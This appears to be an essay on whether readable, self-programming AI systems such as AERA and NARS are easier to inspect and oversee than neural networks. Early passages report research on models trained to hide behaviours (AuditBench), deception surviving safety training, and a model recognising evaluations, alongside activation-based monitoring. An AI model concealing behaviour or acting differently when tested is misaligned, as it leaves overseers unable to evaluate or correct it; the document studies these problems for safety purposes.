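Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues examined three circuits in detail, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Llama 3.3, the model in AuditBench, has 70 billion weights.

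Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build leading models this way. They have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations. In two small tests, changing a concept in the sparse model moved the ordinary model's output in the expected direction, though one effect was weaker than the other.

### From full explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a network completely by breaking it into readable parts. Lindsey describes a substantial shift over the past year towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted actions. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them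 reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Full explanation is no longer the main goal of two leading teams, which supports Thórisson's view that large networks are hard to read. Both teams still think partial readings can be useful.

### When further training changes what a network pursues

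A gradient-trained network can acquire new aims whenever its developers train it further. In AuditBench, training on one set of 6,000 conversations was enough to instil a hidden behaviour, though only half of the conversations showed it. A second round of training made the models much less likely to disclose the behaviour but did not remove it. Some of AuditBench's 14 behaviours are habits rather than aims, but the result shows that training can remove the easiest evidence of a change without reversing it.

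Even an overseer who knew exactly what the new training examples contained could be wrong about what the network would pursue afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on a narrow task led to broad misalignment, and other work in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training.

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a complete record of what training changed, but the record is a huge list of numbers. The same comparison in AERA would give a list of added and deleted models that a person could read. Comparing a network's activations before and after training is more informative. In another experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, an AI agent using such comparisons inferred the subject of the additional training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the network. That training was narrow, so the experiment doesn't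 show that an overseer could detect a gradual change of aims during broad training.

Behavioural tests can also mislead people about a new model. Nanda recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but was also much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers calculated the difference between its activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. Once they subtracted this difference from the activations, the model no longer seemed to recognise the tests, and they could measure misalignment again.

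## Whether readable symbols tell a reviewer what a system means

The words in a program's rules are no evidence that the program understands anything, because it runs the same way whatever words its author chooses for its parts. Much of the appeal of explicit knowledge is that a rule containing a word like "bird" or "safe" seems to need no guessing, unlike a label on a feature inside a neural network, which is openly a guess. The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in 1976 that this impression is often an illusion.

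### Taking the names away

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott criticised other researchers for using "wishful mnemonics". An article in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, explains these as names for what a programmer would like a program to do rather than what it does. McDermott's main example, reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), is a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. The researcher thereby assumes what he needs to show, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it performed part of understanding.

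*Truly Part of You* describes Drew McDermott's test for facts represented in a program. A program might represent the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second symbol G1073, the program contains only the fact that happiness is a G1073, which looks much less impressive.

The same test works on rules. Suppose a delivery robot uses these two to decide whether to enter a room R:

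```
safe(R)  ← empty(R), lit(R)
enter(R) ← safe(R), target(R)
```

With arbitrary tokens, they become:

```
G1(R) ← G2(R), G3(R)
G4(R) ← G1(R), G5(R)
```

The robot would behave exactly as before. A reader can still work out that G4 requires G2, G3 and G5, and that the robot could never reach G4 without the upper rule. But the reader can't tell from the page that the rules are about rooms, let alone safety.

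Some of the meaning comes back when the reader follows the tokens to the robot's sensors and motors. Suppose they connect like this:

| Token | Original name | Connection to the world |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | empty | The motion detector has registered nothing for ten seconds |
| G3 | lit | The light meter reads above 50 |
| G5 | target | The room number matches the one on the parcel |
| G4 | enter | The wheels drive the robot through the door |

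G1 has no connection of its own. It stands for ten seconds without movement in a room with enough light, so a room with a gas leak or a sleeping child would count as "safe". A reviewer could easily miss this when reading the original names, but would probably notice it when reading the tokens, because they would have to look at the sensors to understand them. A reviewer could therefore apply McDermott's test by hiding the names and restoring each one only after checking what it connects to.

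AERA does fairly well on the test with its low-level symbols and less well with its high-level goals. Its models already have arbitrary labels, and its designers tied words such as "hand" and "position" to sensor data. But in its interview experiments, the goal of "pleasing the interviewer" meant only getting a "thank you" or a new question, so only the goal's name connects it to pleasure.

### Rules without their reasons

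Even when every name is accurate, a reader may not learn why a rule is right. The classic case is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. Its rules came from medical experts, and it could print them in plain English. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, tried to use the rules to teach medical students. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, explains why this was difficult.

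One of Mycin's rules prohibits the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't give this reason. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he had understood every word of the rule but not why it was correct. He had also labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but came to think it would have been more accurate to label them as the team's representations of what three named doctors knew.

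The missing reason matters when an exception comes up. If a young child has an infection that could be fatal, a doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth may decide to break it. Someone who has only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would be sensible or disastrous. An overseer of a readable system can likewise see what the system would do in a new situation, but not whether the rule still makes sense there.

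Clancey also found that MYCIN's rules contained information that nobody had stated explicitly. MYCIN checked a rule's conditions in the order listed, and that order could matter medically. One rule, for instance, listed "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", which reflected a strategy for narrowing down a diagnosis. But the order of the rules themselves reflected only when people had entered them. If MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids, it was because the rule about alcoholism had a lower number. A reader who assumed that the order of the rules also reflected medical reasoning would be wrong.

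The numbers were ambiguous too. That same rule gave E. coli a certainty of 0.4 as the cause of meningitis in certain patients taking steroids. According to Clancey, numbers like this generally mixed the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment, so a reader couldn't tell how much of the 0.4 reflected each. NARS avoids this problem because its formulas define both of its numbers in terms of evidence.

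Some of MYCIN's concepts also became broader as people added rules. "Significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. MYCIN still gave correct advice, so people couldn't tell from its performance that the word had become vague. Clancey originally thought that a better-organised set of rules would prevent such broadening, but by 1993 he considered broadening an inherent part of changing any representation.

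The team that reorganised MYCIN's knowledge for a successor, NEOMYCIN, spent many hours consulting the people who had written the rules. A self-programming system writes its own rules, so reviewers have no rule writers to consult. AERA proposes a causal model because one event came before another, and there may be no deeper reason to recover. The model's success rate is a good reason to rely on it in familiar conditions, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide when to make an exception.

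Clancey found that doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct either. Requiring a reason for every rule would hold a readable system to a higher standard than many human experts meet.

### Names for concepts that a program invents

When a program creates its own concepts, it is also possible that no person knows what they mean. DreamCoder, a well-known example from 2021, alternates between searching for short programs that solve a set of tasks and looking for pieces of code that recur in its solutions. It adds the most useful pieces to a library as functions, which makes the next search easier.

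Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, point out that DreamCoder's libraries are not necessarily interpretable, since a reader needs to know both the subject and the formal notation. Their own system, LILO, uses a language model to help write the solutions and a faster tool called Stitch to find the recurring pieces. For a set of solved programs, Stitch looks for the function f that minimises

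length of f + total length of all the programs rewritten to use f

In the string-editing tasks, for example, many solutions contained this expression for "any vowel":

```
(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))
```

It consists of nine symbols, not counting brackets and quotation marks. If ten programs contain it, it takes up 90 symbols. Defining it once and referring to it ten times takes about 9 + 10 = 19. Stitch would therefore add it to the library, but under a label such as fn_42. The formula scores a function by how much space it saves, whether or not it matches a concept people have. Vowels are a familiar concept, but another function might save just as much space without matching any concept people know.

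LILO then prompts a language model to write a name and a short description for each function, based on examples of its use. The model named fn_42 `vowel_regex`. Grand and colleagues tested the effect of these names on three kinds of task: editing strings, answering questions about simple scenes, and drawing shapes. The table shows the share of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Strings | Scenes | Drawing |
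|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| With a library of unnamed functions | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| With machine-written names added | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Full LILO, which adds a systematic search for programs | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

This is close to McDermott's test with a language model as the reader. Without names, the model often used the functions in the wrong places. Names raised its score on strings by almost ten percentage points, though it still did worse than with no library. The improvement on scenes was small compared with the differences between runs, and scores on drawing didn't improve. Grand and colleagues say the names make the library easier for people to read too, but these scores measure only how well the model used the library.

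Some of the names and descriptions were misleading. LILO named two polygon-drawing functions for moving and rotating in a loop, which is how the code works but not what it draws. LILO also names functions one after another, so a mistake can spread. It correctly described one polygon function as increasing an angle with each step, then included a similar idea in its descriptions of two other functions, ambiguously in one and wrongly in the other. Grand and colleagues suspect that such errors explain why names didn't help with drawing.

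A name can also be narrower than the code it labels. LILO represents a consonant as anything that is not a vowel, which would include digits and hyphens. This would matter only if a string contained one.

A wrong name can hurt a system's performance only if part of the system uses the name. In a separate test, Grand and colleagues gave the finished libraries to a search program that used no language. It solved 64.3 per cent of the string tasks with LILO's library and 41.6 per cent with DreamCoder's. Because the program didn't use the names, it would have done equally well if all of them had been wrong. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a system that works well has accurate labels.

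LILO also rebuilds its whole library in every round, which lets it discard poor functions it found early. Many functions survive from one round to the next, but a reviewer would need to check which of the functions they recognized had changed.

### Can AERA and NARS explain themselves?

Where labels are unreliable, a system could instead explain its own decisions. Rörbeck (2022) assessed how well existing designs could do this in *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Reykjavik University. Rörbeck required that a system be able to handle causal knowledge, inspect and revise what it knows, estimate its confidence, and reason.

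Rörbeck compared four designs on paper and rejected two. SOAR, an older general-purpose design, learns some of its preferences from rewards, which leaves little trace of why it prefers an action. LIDA, which imitates human cognition, was too complicated for the study and put too little emphasis on self-inspection. Rörbeck examined the other two, AERA and NARS, in more detail with examples.

In the AERA example, a simulated robot arm holds a cube and has to move a sphere to position 15. A display tool shows the steps behind the arm's first movement. AERA started from the goal for the sphere, derived the sub-goal of having the hand at position 0, and then derived the command to move the hand by −25. The tool can also trace AERA's prediction that the hand would be empty to the model responsible and the "release" command that had triggered it.

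The NARS examples are simpler. If NARS has stored that gulls are swimmers, it can answer "gull" when asked what is a swimmer. It can also store that event E2 follows event E1, and use that to answer what leads to E2. Rörbeck concluded that NARS can give a causal explanation only when its knowledge has this form. Even then, the evidence is that one event came after the other. A falling barometer comes before a storm without causing it, so NARS could offer the barometer as the explanation.

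Rörbeck judged AERA capable of producing causal explanations. The arm example supports this in that the necessary information is there, but a person extracted it with the display tool. Rörbeck wrote only that it is "quite conceivable" that AERA could learn to explain itself if it had that goal. The thesis defines a good explanation as one that serves its purpose and that an experiment can confirm. For example, if someone says a door didn't open because it was locked, one can unlock it and try again. Rörbeck didn't apply this standard to AERA's explanations, or test whether they helped anyone understand what it was doing.

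The thesis has other weaknesses. Its passage on why NARS's answers may not be causal still contains the note "TBD: add example". Thórisson, who leads the work on AERA, supervised the thesis, and Wang, who designed NARS, was a co-adviser. Both sat on the examining committee, and the title page lists no separate examiner. The thesis is best read as an informed argument that these designs suit explanation. It does not establish how well they would do in practice.

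### Do people catch more errors when they can see the workings?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues reported four experiments, with 3,800 participants, on how people understand models. Their model, much simpler than anything in AERA, estimated the price of a New York apartment by adding up a few weighted features.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online were divided at random into five groups. One group saw the formula of a model with two features, and another saw the formula of a model with eight. Two more groups saw only the predictions of these models, and the fifth had no model. After practising on ten apartments, the participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new ones, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. All four groups saw the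 same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of them.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. This is evidence for the value of readable models, since predicting what a system will do is one of an overseer's main tasks. However, they didn't follow the model's advice more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. They should have done so on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than they were.

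The last apartment was chosen to test whether people would correct an obvious error by the model. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. The formula showed the cause of the error, yet people who could see it corrected the price less than people who could not.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected errors better than people who had seen it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people got a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the note essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with information,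 so they paid less attention to the apartment itself.

These participants were members of the public doing a short online task for a few dollars. They had no training in checking models, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the formula. A professional reviewer with more time should do better. But the formula had at most eight features, and people who saw all eight were already worse at predicting the model's output than those who saw two. A reviewer may not notice an error just because it is visible. Showing the reviewer unusual cases, or asking for a judgement before revealing the system's answer, might help as much as the readable model does.

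### What explicit structure makes possible

None of this makes explicit knowledge useless to an overseer. Its strongest advantage is that a reviewer can ask exact questions and get answers that match what the program did. MYCIN could already do this in the 1970s. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. When the user typed WHY several times, MYCIN traced its reasons step by step:

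1. If the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is not immunosuppressed (rule 343).
2. If the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has not received steroids (rule 395).
3. Steroids would point to particular bacteria as the cause of the meningitis (rule 543).

The user answered no. When the user later asked how MYCIN had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, it cited rule 395 and that earlier question. A doctor could see from this that MYCIN had inferred the answer without asking about steroids directly. If the patient was taking them, the doctor would know which answer or rule to doubt.

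Changes can be equally precise. If the delivery robot's owner wants "safe" to exclude gas leaks, adding one condition to the first rule affects every decision that depends on G1 and nothing else. By contrast, editing a description of a language model's activations often doesn't have the intended effect.

Explicit code also lets a reviewer check a label, which is the best answer to McDermott. A reviewer can run `vowel_regex` on all 26 letters and confirm that it accepts exactly five. Grand and colleagues could tell that some descriptions were wrong by comparing them with the code. A label on a network's feature is much harder to test this way, because nobody can run the feature on every possible text. Explicit concepts are also harder to check when they depend on a long chain of other concepts or on the outside world. For example, testing G1 on a finite list of rooms would not settle whether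 it means "safe".

Missing reasons can also be made explicit. Clancey's team wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating them to the stages of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism, it gave the reason that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. People had to supply the stages, but the same few ideas then explained many rules. A self-programming system might be able to do something similar if its seed included general knowledge of how things work.

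How much a reviewer learns from readable symbols depends on the reviewer. Clancey came to see a "glass box" as a relationship between a design and the practices of the people who use it. MYCIN's rules were much clearer to an infectious disease specialist than to a computer scientist.

### Explaining one decision and ruling out others

In all the successful cases of tracing, from MYCIN's answers to AERA's robot arm, the trace explains a decision the system has already made. Such an explanation needs only one chain of rules from the inputs to the action. To establish that a system will never take a given action, a reviewer has to show that no chain of rules leads to it from any possible input.

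A reviewer can do this for a small set of rules. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the delivery robot could ever enter an unlit room. The only rule that leads to G4 requires G1, and the only rule that leads to G1 requires G3, the reading from the light meter. As long as the robot has no other way to enter a room, it will never enter one where the meter reads 50 or less. This holds even for rooms where nobody has tested the robot, which trial runs alone could not establish. The work grows with the number of rules and the ways they can combine.

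For a self-programming system, the conclusion lasts only until the next relevant change. Suppose the robot watches a human courier and learns to go wherever someone calls it:

```
G4(R) ← G8(R)
```

Here G8 means that the microphone has picked up a voice from the room. The robot can now enter in the dark. Every explanation of its past decisions is still correct, but the guarantee no longer holds. To keep it, the designers would have to prevent the robot from adding such rules, or make it check each new rule against the requirement before using it.

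Thórisson told Muehlhauser that a constructivist system should grow "in a reasonably predictable way" from its seed, guided by its drives. He also wanted its pieces to be small enough to have highly predictable running times. Predictable running times would help the system plan its work, but they don't limit what thousands of pieces could do together. Reading a trace of the system's past decisions doesn't limit that either.

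Names can also mislead people about what a proof guarantees. The proof about the robot concerns G3, so it rules out entering a room when the light meter gives a low reading. If the meter is broken and always reads 80, the robot can enter a completely dark room without violating the guarantee. The proof doesn't protect the sleeping child in that case, even if the owner reads the result as "the robot only enters safe rooms".

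## How inspection scales with the size and speed of a system

The proof about the delivery robot took only a few lines because the robot had only a few rules. Suppose a larger system contains 10,000 small models and a reviewer needs one minute to read each. Reading them all once would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work.

But models also work together. In the example of the bus to Reykjavik University, AERA's prediction came from one general model and several others that limited it. With 10,000 models, there are about 50 million pairs. At one minute per pair and 2,000 working hours per year, one person would need over 400 years to check them all. Checking every group of three at the same rate would take more than a million years.

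### When modules shorten the work

Most of this checking would be unnecessary if most models couldn't affect each other. For example, the designers could divide the 10,000 models into 100 modules of 100 models each and let the modules influence each other only through a short list of permitted messages.

| What the reviewer checks | Number | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Every model | 10,000 | 167 hours |
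| Every pair of models | 49,995,000 | 417 working years |
| Every pair within the same module | 495,000 | 4.1 working years |
| Every pair of modules | 4,950 | 83 hours |

Checking how two modules interact takes more than a minute. But even at a full day per pair, the total would be about 24 years of work instead of 417, and a team of 24 people could finish in a year.

The saving disappears if the modules aren't separate. AERA's models share one memory, and any model can use any fact that matches its pattern. Software could list which models can supply facts to which others. If each model supplied only ten others, there would be 100,000 connections, and one person could check them in less than a year. But a model about "any object with a position" would connect to a large part of the system. The models also share processor time, so a burst of urgent work in one area could delay a model in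 a logically unrelated area.

### What happened to large rule bases

People have maintained rule bases with thousands of rules by hand. One example is XCON, which the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to work out which parts a customer's order needed and how they fitted together. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that expanding XCON from a prototype with about 750 rules in 1980 to about 3,500 rules took more than 50 person-years. Nearly half of the added rules refined what the program already did. The rest covered new types of computer and new tasks, such as laying out cables.

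Explicit rules worked better for DEC than the ordinary programs it had tried before. Three attempts with ordinary programs had failed, at least partly because it was hard to understand how the programs' parts interacted. XCON, which used explicit rules, configured more than 97 per cent of the orders for one family of computers.

Bobrow and colleagues give an example of a rule in simplified English: if the program is fitting modules into a box and has decided which one to try, it moves on to checking the panel space for a multiplexer. An engineer could easily understand this rule, but most of the work happens in other rules, which a reader has to find to learn what happens next.

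*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Half of 6,200 rules a year is about 12 per working day. A person could read that many in a quarter of an hour, so the difficulty must have been in working out what the changes would do.

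Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and explain that large rule bases usually don't specify what each rule is for. When several rules apply at once, such systems often use a built-in preference to choose between them, such as favouring the more specific rule. Adding a new rule can therefore stop an old one from running, even if nobody has changed the old one. Software can help by working out which of two rules is more specific, but the number of ways to match up their variables grows exponentially. Two rules with five variables each allow up to 5⁵ = 3,125 matchings, and two with ten each allow up to ten billion. Yen and colleagues used extra information about the variables to rule out most of them.

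DEC's product knowledge eventually became too complex for one person to maintain, as Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*. The XCON team split the rules into modules, and each maintainer specialised in some of the modules. An outside reviewer would have needed help from several specialists, and might still have missed problems in how the modules worked together.

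People seem to have found many of XCON's errors by using it. A group at DEC collected reports of problems and sorted them by cause, such as a wrong description of a part or an incomplete rule. A specific person was responsible for fixing each kind. This is a sensible way to improve a program whose mistakes waste money and time, but an overseer can't rely on it if the first mistake might be a disaster.

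At AT&T, Wright and colleagues built a program called PROSE to configure telephone equipment. They wrote its knowledge in a deliberately limited language that had no way to express "not" and only a restricted form of "or". These limits let software find contradictions in the rules, often before the program ran. For example, two kinds of circuit board shared the seven slots on one type of shelf. If an order called for five of one kind and three of the other, the software could detect that it broke the rule limiting the total to seven. Product experts could also understand the rules with a little help.

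The restrictions caused no major problems for the products PROSE handled. A self-programming system meant to learn things its designers didn't anticipate would probably need a more expressive language, and might lose some of this automatic checking.

### Cyc and its exceptions

Cyc is a much larger collection of explicit knowledge. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, after his work on Eurisko, to give computers common sense. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) notes that the project continues. Cyc contains millions of assertions, and a person reading one per minute would need more than eight working years to read each million.

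Its developers manage this size by dividing the knowledge into contexts called microtheories. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with Gary Marcus, reports about 10,000 named contexts. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) describes another system that uses the same method. Two contradictory physics models can sit in separate microtheories, and each query uses only the microtheories it needs, which greatly reduces the work of drawing conclusions.

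Microtheories also inherit from each other, so a false statement in a general one reaches all the specific ones below it. The general microtheories are therefore the best place for a reviewer with limited time to start.

Reading an assertion in Cyc doesn't show whether it applies in a given case, because almost all Cyc assertions are true only by default. Lenat and Marcus give the example that teachers usually sit for much of the day. Gym teachers are an exception, a particular gym teacher might be an exception to that, and that teacher's behavior might change during recovery from an injury. A reviewer has to look for all the relevant exceptions before drawing a conclusion from the rule.

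*Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes an earlier complaint that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents and limitations. Cyc was about 30 years old by then. Although its assertions were written to be explicit, other researchers lacked the evidence to learn from its mistakes.

### What theory rules out

No software can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavior, however readable the programs are. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953. His theorem covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack.

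The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no method can determine, for all programs, whether a program ever finishes. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever open a certain valve. For any program P, we could write a new program that simulates P and opens the valve only if P finishes. Running the checker on the new program would then determine whether P ever finishes. This contradicts Turing's result, so the checker can't exist.

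Overseers have several ways to work within the limits of Rice's theorem. A reviewer can still prove things about a particular program, as with the delivery robot. A checker can return "don't know" for difficult programs, and an overseer can then refuse to run them. Designers can also use a restricted language in which the checks always finish. The theorem gives neural networks no advantage, because it applies equally to a language-model agent that runs in a loop with unlimited memory.

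For simpler models, a correct answer can always be found, but finding it may take too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares how hard it is to answer three types of question about different models. The delivery robot's original rules can illustrate all three. Suppose the robot refuses to enter the room on the parcel's label because the room is dark and someone is moving in it.

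- How few facts would have to change for the robot to enter? Two, because the room would have to be both lit and empty.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever else is true? A single fact is enough, either the darkness or the movement.
- If a reviewer knows only that it is the right room, in how many of the remaining cases would the robot enter? In one of four.

Three yes-or-no inputs give eight possible cases, but 50 give more than a million billion. The table shows whether there is a method that avoids this rapid growth. "Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube. "Hard" means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, and a linear model adds up weighted inputs, like the formula for apartment prices.

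| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Networks with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that alter the answer | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees the answer | Hard | Easy | Even harder |
| Number of cases that give a certain answer | Easy | Hard | Hard |

These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, since the networks are not easier on any of the three questions. But neither trees nor linear models are easy on all three, so whether a model is tractable depends on what the overseer wants to know.

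A self-programming system also contains many small models instead of one. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies how hard it is to explain decisions that several simple models make jointly. With decision trees, several kinds of explanation become tractable if there are only a few trees, though the work can still grow steeply with each added tree. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees the answer remains hard even with few trees. Using fewer linear models doesn't help in the same way. AERA's models form chains and don't vote, so these results don't apply to it directly, but they give a reason to doubt that a system will be easy to explain just because its parts are.

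These are all worst-case results. The cases an overseer cares about may be much easier, and practical software often solves large instances of problems that are hard in theory. The comparison also assumes models of similar size, but a decision tree might have to be far larger than a network to do the same job. Even when an answer is quick and correct, the person who reads it may learn little from it.

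### Reviewing a system that keeps changing

A review of a self-programming system starts to go out of date as soon as the system learns something new. Nivel and colleagues expect AERA's components to be "continually added and deleted" during normal operation. They also want such systems to work for long periods without their designers readjusting them.

A simple calculation shows when a reviewer can keep up. If a system starts with N unread models and adds c new ones per day, and a reviewer reads r per day, the reviewer catches up after

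days = N / (r − c)

An eight-hour day at one minute per model gives r = 480. With N = 10,000 and 100 new models per day, the reviewer catches up after about 26 working days. With 400 new models per day, catching up takes 125 working days, and with 480 or more, the reviewer never catches up. More reviewers would help, but they would have to tell each other about interactions between the parts they had read.

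S1 wrote only about five pages of code per hour of observation, which is slow enough for people to read along. A system that ran on faster computers or learned from many sources at once could easily write code faster than people could read it.

Once reviewers have read the whole system, they can save a lot of time by reading only what has changed, as programmers routinely do. This also makes new exceptions easier to notice. For example, a reviewer would see at once that AERA had added a condition to its general model of buses.

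Changed rules also interact with unchanged ones. At one minute per comparison, comparing one new model with 9,999 others takes about 167 hours, as long as reading the whole system. If half the rules in a system change in a year, as in XCON, about three-quarters of all pairs include at least one changed rule (1 − 0.5²).

Changes that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose a reviewer approves the delivery robot's rule to go wherever someone calls it, because the caller presumably wants it to come in. A month later, the robot starts to treat loudspeaker sound as a voice, and the reviewer approves this because it helps the robot hear announcements. Now the robot will enter a dark room where a radio is playing. Neither change mentions darkness, so a reviewer could easily miss their combined effect.

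A list of changed rules can also leave out important changes, because the reliability scores and priorities that govern AERA's behaviour can shift without any change to the text of a model.

An overseer could avoid many of these problems by running two copies of the system. One would learn while the other, which people had reviewed, did the work without changing. After each review, the new version would replace the working copy. This would work well for a factory robot that could wait a month for an update, but the working copy couldn't adapt to anything new between updates, and the ability to adapt is the main reason for building a constructivist system.

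Nivel and colleagues also write that an AERA system "cannot be controlled directly by any external operator". It takes indirect instructions and evaluates them using its existing knowledge. Reviewers who found a fault in a running system would therefore need a separate way to stop it or edit its memory.

### Can machines do the reading?

AI systems can read code much faster than people, and they have become good at finding faults in it. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 per cent of the security flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. An AI reviewer could probably read 10,000 small models in a day, and reread them whenever the system changed.

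Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026, shows what happens after the reading. Among other things, the company uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws, then reports the flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each program. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, which gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
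|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers repaired | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, so the models were usually right when they reported a flaw. But people had reviewed only about a sixth of the findings, and maintainers had repaired about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". In early October it had reported over 29,000 possible flaws and about 6,000 reviews. Less than four weeks later, it reported almost 9,000 more possible flaws but only about 400 more reviews.

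Critics give an even lower figure for repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with 4,866 others reported to maintainers. It isn't clear why the count of 217 differs from the dashboard's 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that total findings had grown by nearly 12,000 since September, while those marked as fixed had grown by 15.

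Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts only part of this criticism, pointing out that the public figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own software. Anthropic also notes that repairs take a long time, so more of the reported flaws may still be repaired. Even so, finding possible flaws has become much faster than deciding what to do about them.

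Anthropic has tried to remove the delay by offering maintainers unreviewed reports. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and another six were real but of low severity. This is much worse than the firms' 94 per cent, though curl is only one project. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the firms count a bug as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

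An overseer of a self-programming system would have some advantages over these maintainers. Many maintainers look after software that millions of people already use, while an overseer could keep a new rule switched off until someone had dealt with every warning. The system could also propose its own repairs. But people would still have to decide which warnings mattered, and each repair would be another change to review.

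The AI reviewer is also a gradient-trained network, so relying on it partly brings back the problem that readable rules were meant to avoid. This matters less when the reviewer reports a fault, since a person can often reproduce the fault without knowing how the network found it, but a report that everything is fine can't be checked that way. If a model finds 85 per cent of known flaws, tools for reading networks can't yet reliably show why it missed the other 15.

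### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

A formal proof is a much better reason to believe that a program has no faults of a certain kind. The overseer first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small checking program verifies each step. The overseer has to trust the checker but not the author of the proof, so even an untrustworthy AI could write it.

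Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. When researchers verified seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009, it had only about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods, and ran to about 200,000 lines. It held only if the hardware and the program that translated the C code worked correctly. With that much work required, nobody could have verified a system that rewrote itself every day.

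Language models can now write proofs that a checker accepts, which removes much of this labour. Developers could require a self-programming system to supply a proof with every change it makes to itself, and the checker could reject any change without one. The system might then have to give up useful changes that it couldn't prove safe. Anything it learned about the outside world would also be hard to cover with proofs, because no proof can guarantee that a ball will keep rolling as it has in the past.

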